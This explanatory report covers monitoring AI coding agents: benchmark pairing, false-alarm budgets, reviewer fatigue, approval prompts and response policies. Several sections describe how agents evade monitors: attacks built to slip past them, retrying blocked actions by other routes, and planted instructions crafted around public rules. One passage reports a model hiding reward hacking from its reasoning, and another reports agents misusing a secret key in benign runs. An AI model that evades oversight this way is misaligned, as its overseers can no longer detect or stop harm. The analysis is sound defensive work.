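Good pairs of harmful and harmless runs are hard to make. Kucukkurt and Elasky (2026), in *releasing benign trajectories for monitoringbench*, started from a published set of attacks by Claude Opus 4.5. They had the same model do the same 116 tasks without any instruction to cause harm, and they matched 550 harmless runs to 550 attacks so that each task appeared equally often in both groups. The format still revealed which runs were attacks. Every shell call in the attacks named its input `cmd`, while every one in the harmless runs named it `command`, although the two do the same thing. A rule that looked for `cmd` would have scored almost perfectly on this data but been useless on any other.

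Kucukkurt and Elasky rewrote the harmless runs to use `cmd`. They also cut the step in which an agent submits its work, because all the harmless runs ended with it and only 78% of the attacks did. Some differences remain. The harmless runs average 24.4 steps and the attacks 27.8, so a rule that counted steps would still do slightly better than it should.

An agent can also misbehave without harmful instructions. A language model screened the 550 runs without such instructions and rated 12 as highly suspicious. In nine, the agent had read a sensitive database key and copied it into its solution or used it unnecessarily. In the other three, it had installed software from unauthorised addresses. Kucukkurt and Elasky replaced all 12. Replacing them keeps the labels clean but removes awkward cases that live traffic will contain, so a team that does the same should test its rules separately on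 the discarded runs.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested model-based monitors on even closer pairs. They cut a harmful transcript where the agent commits to something harmful and gave it a new ending in which the agent refuses. They had set the monitors to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs, but with most of the underlying models, the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitors were responding partly to the request. A rule that checks only tool calls should avoid this mistake, because the refusal contains no harmful call, but a rule that searches the whole transcript for suspicious words would probably repeat it.

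The timing of an alarm also matters. One of these monitors flagged 94% of the runs in which a user led the agent to a harmful goal over several requests. But its first flag fell between the first harmful step and the completion of the harm in at most 43%, and most of the other first flags came before the first harmful step. A team testing rules should therefore count a catch only when the rule fired on the harmful action.

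### A rule that detected administration

In August 2026, a developer of an agent monitor published the results of a test of this kind in *the behavioral detection that made us fail in 33 to 33 coin*. One rule was meant to catch agents trying to gain administrator rights. It fired when an agent wrote to a system folder, ran a command like `sudo` or left behind a file that would start a program later. On SLEIGHT-Bench, a public benchmark of attacks meant to evade monitors that also includes harmless runs, the rule fired in 33 of 44 harmful episodes (75%) and 33 of 43 harmless ones (77%). It also fired on all 51 ordinary administrative commands that the developer tried.

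The monitor as a whole did little better. It blocked 50.0% of the harmful episodes and 48.8% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. The developer then demoted the weak rules so they no longer blocked anything, and these rates fell to 9.1% and 4.7%, a ratio of 1.94. If 1 session in 1,000 were harmful, about 1 alarm in 1,000 would have been true before the change and about 1 in 500 after it.

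Even that improvement is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 22 harmful and 21 harmless episodes before the change, and to 4 and 2 after it. One more false alarm would have lowered the ratio after the change to 1.3, and one fewer would have raised it to 3.9. Demoting the rules still made sense, because a monitor that blocks half of all harmless sessions is unusable, but the monitor now misses ten of every eleven harmful episodes.

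The developer also tested whether twelve other measures of the agent's behaviour could separate harmful episodes from ordinary ones. On 40 episodes in which the rule had fired, half of them harmful, the best measure did barely better than chance.

The developer has a business in this area, which is a reason for caution, although the results count against its own product. SLEIGHT-Bench wasn't designed to test rules on administrator rights, and its attacks are meant to be hard to spot, so the same rules might catch more of the harm that a careless agent does. It also contains no network actions, so the developer couldn't test a rule that raises an alarm only once the agent connects to an outside address. The developer concludes that watching an agent's behaviour doesn't work as a way to judge its intent. One set of rules and 87 episodes can't support such a broad conclusion, and the language-model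 judge in StepShield, which had a likelihood ratio of 17, is evidence against it.

A rule that fails on matched pairs may still help find harmful sessions in live traffic. Suppose 2% of a company's sessions involve administrative work, and all the harmful sessions are among them. A rule that fires in 75% of the harmful sessions, 77% of the harmless administrative ones, and no others flags about 1.5% of all harmless sessions. Its likelihood ratio on the company's traffic is about 49. But the rule achieves this only by finding administrative sessions, so its alarms don't help a reviewer decide which of those sessions are harmful.

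A team shouldn't use a false positive rate from matched pairs to predict precision on live traffic. The harmless halves of the pairs are hard negatives, and the rule flags 77% of them but only 1.5% of all the company's harmless sessions. The team needs a sample of ordinary sessions to estimate how many false alarms the rule will raise.

### Declaring what an agent may do

One way to tell a monitor what somebody authorised is to write it down. The same developer gave the monitor a declaration of the tools each agent was allowed to use, and the monitor treated anything outside it as suspicious. This eliminated all the false alarms, but the monitor missed all 54 harmful runs because every one stayed within the declared scope.

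This follows from the design, because a monitor that raises an alarm only when an agent leaves a permitted set of actions can't detect harm that consists entirely of permitted actions. For example, an agent that may read the customer database and send email can email the database to a stranger without raising an alarm. The declaration still limits the damage, since an agent without access to email can't send anything that way. But a team has to test harm detection separately from damage limitation, because a false positive rate of zero on its own would have made this monitor look excellent.

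A rule with a more detailed scope can catch more. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes an incident in which an agent booking a gym session cancelled somebody else's reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system. Its permissions specified which functions it could call but not whose reservations it could change, so no barrier around the agent would have stopped it. A rule that checked whether the reservation belonged to the agent's user could have. Such rules take more work to write because the monitor needs data on who owns each record. They will also raise false alarms whenever a user has permission to act for somebody else and the monitor has no record of it.

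### Behavioural twins

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a similar problem in detecting agents that employees use without their company's approval. The paper distinguishes a running program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, which is the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave the same way but have different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same answer for both, so if one is an unapproved agent and the other is an ordinary script, it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

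Canale and Soulis tested this on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were twins, which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI, such as a public index of software packages. One behavioural rule looked for scripts that had a secure web connection and had started a command shell. It flagged 9 of the 12 agents and 4 of the 9 harmless workloads (the three twins and an ordinary software installation), giving a likelihood ratio of 1.7. The researchers also built a detector that checks whether the connection goes to a known AI service. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in most of its runs.

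The test is too small to establish error rates, and Canale and Soulis had corrected their detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases. Identity helps only if the detector can recognise it, and theirs missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the detector's catalogue. They acknowledge that a behavioural detector with more detailed data, such as the timing of responses, might separate some of the pairs that their simple rules couldn't.

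A team that monitors approved agents cannot separate harmful calls from harmless ones by which program made them, because the same agent makes both. Sophos suggests adjusting some rules to allow for known agents. That is reasonable for a company looking for human intruders, but it would exempt the activity that a team monitoring agents wants to watch. Checking what the agent acts on is more useful, such as which server receives a file, who owns a record or which project a folder belongs to.

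### Tuning rules by the cause of their alarms

When a rule raises many false alarms, they often have only a few causes. Klaus Julisch, a researcher at IBM, argued in *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency* that operators of intrusion detection systems should find and remove these causes instead of handling alarms one by one. He returned to the subject in *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis* (2003).

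A patent application by Dacier and Julisch (2003), *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms*, describes software that groups alarms that probably share a cause. Each alarm has attributes, such as its type, source, target and time, and each attribute can have successively broader values. For example, a timestamp can be broadened to Saturday, then to the weekend. The software picks one attribute and replaces its value in every alarm with the next broader one. It repeats this until a single general description covers a chosen minimum number of alarms, then shows the operator that description with a count.

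In one month of data from a commercial system, the 13 largest groups covered 95% of 156,380 alarms. If operators could have removed the causes of all 13, the number of alarms would have fallen from 5,200 a day to about 260. The method clears away repetitive alarms so that people can see the rest, but somebody still has to confirm that each large group is harmless. It doesn't find attacks, since an attack that triggers only a few alarms forms no group.

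For an agent, useful attributes include the rule, the command, the file path, the project and the task. The next table shows an imaginary round of tuning at the company from the earlier calculation, whose agents make a million calls a day, 20 of which are harmful.

| Cause of false alarms | Change to the rules | False alarms left per day | Harmful calls caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | None | 5,000 | 18 | 0.36% |
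| The rule against piping into a shell matches `sha256sum` | Narrow the condition to the exact program name | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% |
| Tests read dummy keys in a project's test folder | Add context by exempting that folder | 1,500 | 17 | 1.1% |
| Routine software builds use `sudo` | Demote the rule so that it only logs | 500 | 13 | 2.5% |

**Narrowing the condition** loses no recall when the rule was matching something by accident, as with `sha256sum`. More often a rule matches a proxy, something that tends to accompany harm without being part of it. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) studied the rules of a commercial security operations centre, a team that watches other organisations' networks. One rule looked for the default name that programs written in Go give when they request a web page, because some malware leaves that name unchanged. Many harmless programs do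 the same, and one of them can set off an alarm with every request. A statistical comparison of 182 rules found that proxies significantly increased analysts' unnecessary work. But so did conditions that were deliberately broad to catch more variants of an attack, so a team that narrows a rule may also lose coverage.

**Adding context.** The same comparison found that rules created more unnecessary work when they didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A monitor that reviews an agent's log can tell them apart, for example by checking whether an attempt to read a credentials file returned a key or an error. A rule that blocks calls before they run can't check the result, but it can use earlier steps, such as whether the agent has just read an unfamiliar web page. The riskiest kind of context is an exemption for a folder or project, because it also covers harmful actions there.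 In the table, the exemption reduces the 18 catches to 17.

A team can delete a rule or demote it. A demoted rule still records its matches, but they no longer go to a reviewer. The operations centre that Teuwen and colleagues studied has demoted about 9,000 of its 290,000 rules and uses their alarms as supporting evidence in other investigations. To choose which rules to demote or delete, a team can compare the precision of each group of alarms. The `sudo` group in the table contained 4 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, about the same precision as the whole set of rules before tuning. Demoting it would keep those 4 true alarms from going to reviewers, so it makes sense only if they can't handle the thousand false ones.

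Age is a poor reason to delete a rule. Over 390 days, the centre's rules produced about 30 million alerts and helped to detect 42 incidents. Ten of these incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One such rule, last updated in 2014 to catch a piece of malware called Zeus, caught a different infection and caused almost no extra work. Four other incidents were detected only by rules at most a week old. Better candidates for deletion are rules that fire equally often on both halves of a matched-pair test and don't help anyone investigate.

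**Recall needs retesting after each exception.** Canale and Soulis's detector at first flagged a harmless script because the script had inherited a setting containing the address of an AI service. They changed the rule to require an actual connection, which removed the false alarm. But the detector can now miss an agent that relies on such a setting, unless it can identify the agent's connection in some other way. A team should therefore rerun all its harmful test sessions after every exception, because several small exceptions can together remove most of a rule's recall. It should also set aside sessions that nobody looks at during tuning, because once an engineer has changed a rule to pass a case, that case shows only that the change worked.

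The numbers of harmful calls in the table are known only because the example is invented. On real traffic, a team has to use its test sessions to estimate how many harmful calls the exception would cause the rule to miss. If those sessions contain no harmful action in the exempted folder, the exception will appear to cause no misses.

### When harmless work changes

A tuned rule can become noisy again even if neither the rule nor the amount of harm changes. Sophos reports that rules that used to fire almost only on malicious activity now fire on harmless coding agents, although it says the shift is not large yet. Suppose a rule catches 10 harmful calls a day and raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is 50%. If developers then install an add-on whose harmless calls match the rule 200 times a day, its precision falls to 4.5%.

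Software updates can also change what a rule's condition means. Canale and Soulis's detector treated a certain folder as a trace of GitHub's command-line coding agent. It reported traces of the agent on a computer where the agent wasn't installed, because a component of the code editor VS Code had started using the same folder.

A team can notice such changes by tracking how often each rule fires per thousand calls and investigating sudden jumps. It can also record new harmless sessions for its matched pairs whenever it adopts a new model, agent or add-on. A rule that passed its test on old sessions may fail on new ones because the agents now write different commands for the same work.

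## Fitting the number of alarms to what reviewers can handle

After the tuning described above, the imaginary company's rules still raise about 500 false alarms a day. Whether that is few enough depends on how many alarms its reviewers can examine.

### The alarm budget

A team can work out how many alarms it can handle by dividing its reviewing time by the time one alarm takes. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, or five minutes each. Suppose the company has two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alarms. Together they have 720 minutes a day, enough for 144 alarms. The tuned rules raise 513 alarms a day, which would take about seven reviewers. The original rules raised 5,018, which would take about 70.

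The budget also sets the largest false positive rate the team can tolerate. If reviewers can examine A alarms a day, the N × b × r true alarms and the N × (1 − b) × f false ones must together come to no more than A. Rearranging gives:

f ≤ (A − N × b × r) / (N × (1 − b))

The company's agents make a million calls a day, 20 of them harmful. Rules with 90% recall raise 18 true alarms, so reviewers can also handle 126 false ones from the 999,980 harmless calls. The largest tolerable false positive rate is therefore about 1.3 in 10,000, one-fortieth of the 0.5% the company started with. At that rate, one alarm in eight would be true.

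Unlike precision, this limit hardly depends on the base rate. If none of the calls were harmful, it would be 1.4 in 10,000, so a team can estimate the limit without knowing how often its agents misbehave. But the limit falls by half if the agents make twice as many calls and the company hires no more reviewers.

Five minutes is probably too short for a true alarm, because somebody has to find out what the agent did and repair it. If each of the 18 true alarms takes 20 minutes, together they take half the day's review time, leaving enough for only 72 false alarms.

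Erbacher gives the example of a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour and occupy nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This exaggerates the problem, because an analyst wouldn't investigate each packet of one connection separately. But even if analysts could review the alarms in groups of a hundred, the network would still need hundreds of analysts on duty.

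### Why too many alarms lower detection

Reviewers who receive more alarms than they can open will miss true ones. If the company's two reviewers pick 144 of the original 5,018 alarms at random each day, they will find a harmful call about every second day. The narrower rules considered earlier caught only 9 of the 20 harmful calls, half as many as the original rules, but raised just 50 false alarms. The reviewers could therefore open every alarm and find all 9, about 17 times as many harmful calls as they would find with the original rules. Sorting the alarms by severity would narrow this gap only if severity is a good guide to which alarms are true.

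Even when an alarm reaches a person, that person may not act on it. In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card data. Target's new malware detector raised an alarm, and staff in Bangalore passed it on to the security operations centre in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Target's staff had also switched off the detector's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, and add that most operations centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

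Alahmadi and her co-authors surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, though the analyst added, "but we still have to look at them". One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. The respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts. If analysts had to read every alert, each would have less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift.

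The interviewees distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers". A false alarm goes off when there is no security event. For example, one centre's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm for a database attack that uses the same words. A benign trigger correctly detects something the organisation has a reason to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that it knows it is running. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers and so doesn't measure how well the tools work.

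In agent monitoring, the two kinds of alarm need different remedies. An engineer can fix a false alarm such as the `sha256sum` match by correcting the condition. That won't help with a benign trigger, such as an agent reading a credentials file because its user asked it to. The team then needs a record of what the user authorised, or a response that is less disruptive when the action turns out to be legitimate. Both kinds take up reviewers' time, and a benign trigger probably takes more because the reviewer has to find out who wanted the action.

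### Why people miss rare harm

People also get worse at spotting something when it is rare, even if they look at every item. Wolfe and colleagues reported this "low-prevalence effect" in 2005 for visual search, the task of finding a target in a picture. People miss the target more often when 1% of pictures contain one than when 50% do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

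One reason people miss rare targets may be that they stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and, after a quarter of the trials, asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Reading a shell command differs from scanning a picture, and the experiment's rare targets still appeared in 10% of trials, thousands of times the imaginary company's base rate. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduces a platform for experiments on security analysts, notes that few such experiments exist, although research on operators in general has found that rare events and frequent false alarms both reduce performance.

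*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in visual search, forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect, and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at didn't reduce it. Becker and colleagues gave 102 students 250 trials, 10% of them with a target, and mixed in 50 more trials with planted targets and feedback. The added trials helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. The benefit was largest when the planted targets resembled the real ones. Many countries already require airports to use a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

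*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to security operations centres by injecting synthetic attacks into the traffic that analysts watch. In a test with 124 students, the method detected a difference in accuracy between a well-configured and a badly configured centre. A team that monitors agents could put a few harmful calls with known answers into its review queue each day. These calls should resemble the harm the team is worried about, and reviewing them would use some of the reviewers' capacity.

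Bayes' rule also applies to reviewers' judgements. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 staff of an operations centre, who correctly told true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. Suppose the company's reviewers are right 83% of the time about both kinds. Of the 18 true and 126 false alarms they can handle, they would confirm 15 true ones and 21 false ones, so more than half of the incidents they report would be false alarms.

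Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and gets steadily worse after that. When the monitor sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64% of all actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result follows from the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges, and the test set was deliberately hard. But the simulation shows how asking a person to review more actions can let more harm through.

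### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports an experiment on how 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, handled an agent's requests for permission. Anthropic sells an alternative to these requests, auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

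The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. These figures imply that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people who have to keep clicking "OK" won't behave safely, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

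People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the article doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Even early in a session, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If the result holds elsewhere, showing fewer prompts won't by itself make users good reviewers.

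The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer with a real project, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each saw only one planted command. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and announced in the same article that it was making that product the default. The comparison also covers only misses. A monitor that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the classifier's 89% needs to be read together with its false positive rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

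People do much better when they are looking for threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players knew the game was about spotting threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, but the average player still missed about a third of them. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

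Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found something similar when people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The seven were less clearly wrong than Anthropic's dangerous commands, so people probably blocked a higher share because such actions were common and the study described each one plainly.

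### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve nearly everything it asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93%, and the August article puts it at 97%. Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules covered a whole interpreter, such as Python. Those rules permit almost anything, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

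Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, which weakens any inference from the approval rate. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect safety reviewer approves 99.99% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%, a difference too small for any realistic survey of approval rates to detect. A rate of 97% is lower than a perfect safety reviewer's, presumably because users also refuse commands that are merely unhelpful.

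Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This is some evidence that people read plans more closely, but they can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety. The planted command is much better evidence because the right response to it is clear.

Users who turn prompts off may still be paying attention. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports. They may be watching for trouble instead of checking each step.

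User review can still fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file.

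Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't measure the rate of harm in either mode, because they leave out sessions that weren't flagged. If the safety systems wrongly flag more auto-mode sessions, that alone would lower the auto-mode percentage. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

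### Matching the response to the cost of a false alarm

A monitor doesn't have to send every alarm to a person. The budget limits only the alarms that people must read, so a team can tolerate many more false alarms from a rule if each one takes little effort to handle.

| Response | What a false alarm costs | What happens if the action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing | It goes ahead, and the record helps a later investigation |
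| Batch it for review | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | It goes ahead, and a reviewer may find it hours later |
| Ask the user | A stopped session and some of the user's attention | The user may refuse it |
| Deny it and let the agent continue | One more attempt by the agent | This call fails, but the agent may try another way |
| Stop the run | The unfinished task | The agent can do nothing more |

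Suppose a response prevents a loss L when the alarm is true and costs c when it is false. With precision p, it is worth using if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means:

L / c > (1 − p) / p

The company's original rules had a precision of 0.36%, so the right-hand side is about 278. If a denied agent needs one minute to find another way, denying the call makes sense whenever the harm would be worse than losing 278 minutes of work, or about four and a half hours. Stopping a run that has taken an hour makes sense only if the harm would be worse than losing 278 hours of work. The same rule can therefore be precise enough for denying calls but not for stopping runs. The calculation assumes that the response prevents the harm.

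Claude Code's auto mode handles most alarms by **deny and continue**. Anthropic says the agent receives the denial and the reason for it, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In a sample of the company's own traffic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At a million calls a day, that rate would produce about 4,000 false alarms, which would take reviewers 333 hours to examine. With deny and continue, agents would make about 4,000 retries instead. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

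This response fails if the agent finds another route to the same harm. Sophos described a Codex session in which the agent spent ten minutes trying variations of a blocked download. That session was probably harmless, but a harmful one could look the same. Auto mode therefore blocks some actions without exception. To send secrets to an outside address, for example, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

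**Asking the user** is most useful when the user has information the monitor lacks, such as whether a request to read a credentials file is legitimate. But people tend to choose it to put off the decision. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the people who reviewed each action (10.9 against 18), but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to better decisions.

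The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval. The most common is a prompt that shows the raw command on one line, which gives the user the least information. Some agents instead ask the user to approve a whole plan, which is easier to understand and takes one decision instead of many. However, approving a plan doesn't protect the user if the agent later departs from it, so the monitor still has to check the individual calls.

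**Batching** works best when many alarms share a cause, because a reviewer can then settle the group with one decision, as in the root-cause tuning described earlier. It suits harm that a team can undo. A team that learns of a leaked key the next morning cannot undo the leak, although it can still replace the key if nobody has used it yet.

### Waiting for a pattern of alarms

A team can also respond to a series of alarms instead of to each one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* develops "waiting-time policies", which specify how long to wait after a signal from an intrusion detection system before acting on it. The paper derives the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The best policy is hard to put into practice, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler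 policy did better than "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

An m-strike policy is easier to calculate by hand, though, and it makes the main trade-off clear. The next table compares flagging a session at its first alarm with flagging it at its fifth, using the company's 5,000 daily sessions of 200 calls each and the original rules.

| Traffic | Flagged at the first alarm | Flagged at the fifth alarm |
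|---|---|---|
| 2 harmful sessions with ten harmful calls each | 2 harmful, about 3,160 harmless | 2 harmful, about 18 harmless |
| The same, with false alarms in groups of ten | 2 harmful, about 500 harmless | 2 harmful, about 500 harmless |
| 20 harmful sessions with one harmful call each | 19 harmful, about 3,150 harmless | Fewer than 1 harmful, about 18 harmless |

In the first row, waiting raises precision from 0.06% to 10%, and the two reviewers would have 36 minutes for each flagged session. In the second row, waiting does not help, because a build script that sets off one false alarm sets off ten. Repeated alarms are strong evidence only if they have separate causes, so a team should count different rules or different commands rather than repeats of the same match. In the third row, the policy misses nearly all the harm. Waiting also lets several harmful calls through before anyone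 responds, so it is a poor choice for a rule about deleting a database.

Auto mode's limit of three denials in a row is a policy of this kind, except that it also blocks each suspicious call before the limit is reached. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of harmless calls, a harmless session of 200 calls would reach three in a row about once in 80,000 sessions. But an agent that has just had a call denied often tries something similar. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false alarm, nearly one in five of these harmless sessions would be sent to a person for review.

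## Allowing for attackers and agents that adapt to the rules

The calculations so far have assumed that rules keep catching the same share of harmful calls. That share can fall after a team installs the rules, because the people or models behind those calls adapt. For example, an agent whose call is denied may try something similar and get through.

### Why signatures are brittle

A rule describes the action that caused some past harm, so it can miss a different action that causes the same harm. Suppose an agent destroyed customer records with a command that deletes a database table, and an engineer wrote a rule to match that command. The rule would not fire if another agent lost the same records by restoring an old backup over them or by deleting the wrong server.

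Security engineers have long had this problem with signatures for malware and intrusions. A signature that matches an email attachment by name fails once somebody renames the file. The security analyst David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain ranks what a detector can look for by how hard it is for an attacker to change. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, the four lowest levels are short-lived values that are easy to change. Above them are the attacker's tools, and at the top is the attacker's behaviour, which the centre's *Threat-Informed Defense is a Mindset* (2025) describes as more stable and harder to change.

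Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, found that 129 of 292 widely used detection rules could miss small variants of the actions they describe, whether deliberate or accidental. A broader condition would match more variants but, as *A closer look at Intrusion Detection System for web applications* (2018) points out, it would also raise more false alarms. When harm is rare, it can add many false alarms for each extra harmful call it catches. If the imaginary company broadens a rule to catch one more harmful call a day, and the new condition also matches another 0.1% of harmless calls, its two reviewers get 1,000 more false alarms a day, which would take them about seven days to read.

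### Outsiders, persistent agents and retrained models

An outsider who plants instructions for an agent may write them so that the agent's actions don't trigger the rules. If the rules are public, as Prempti's are, the outsider can study them in advance, so there may be no failed attempts for the company to notice. Average recall can also hide the drop in detection, because the outsider needs to avoid only the rules that cover one harm. Recall for that harm can fall to nearly zero while the rules work as well as before on everything else.

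An agent can get past a rule just by trying to finish its task, without trying to avoid detection, as when the harmless Codex session that Sophos described switched tools after a block. Monitor designers often intend the agent to find another approach. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a model-based monitor in the code editor Cursor that explains each block, as auto mode does, and the agent can often narrow the action, choose another tool or leave out the risky step. But the agent may also do the same harm with a different tool.

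Suppose a company's rules cover 90% of the forms a harmful action could take, and a blocked agent picks another form at random. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 10% after one attempt, 27% after three and 41% after five. Blocking therefore prevents the harm in only 59% of sessions where the agent is willing to try five times. Retries weaken later review much less, because the first attempt sets off an alarm in 90% of the harmful sessions, and someone who reads the log afterwards can still find those.

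An agent's persistence depends on its training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a model designed to work for long periods often kept trying. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused internal use of the model until it had built new tests and safeguards.

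Training can also change what a model writes, even if nothing has ever blocked the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (gaming the grading instead of doing the task) became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A rule that searched the reasoning for such words could therefore have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

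In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change. The experiment concerns reasoning, not tool calls, but a new model may also prefer different commands. If a company switches models, recall could then change in every session on the same day. It might even rise if the new model prefers commands that the rules cover.

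### How falling recall lowers precision

When attackers and agents adapt to the rules, the monitor raises fewer true alarms. The number of false alarms stays the same, because they come from people and agents doing harmless work, who have no reason to change what they do. If recall falls from 90% to 30% while the base rate and the false positive rate stay the same, the odds that an alarm is true fall to a third of what they were, by the odds form of Bayes' rule.

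The table applies this to the company's 20 harmful calls in a million, first with the original rules and then with a set that just fits the reviewers' budget of 144 alarms a day.

| Rules | Recall | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 18 | 5,000 | 0.36% |
| Original | 30% | 6 | 5,000 | 0.12% |
| Within the budget | 90% | 18 | 126 | 12.5% |
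| Within the budget | 30% | 6 | 126 | 4.5% |

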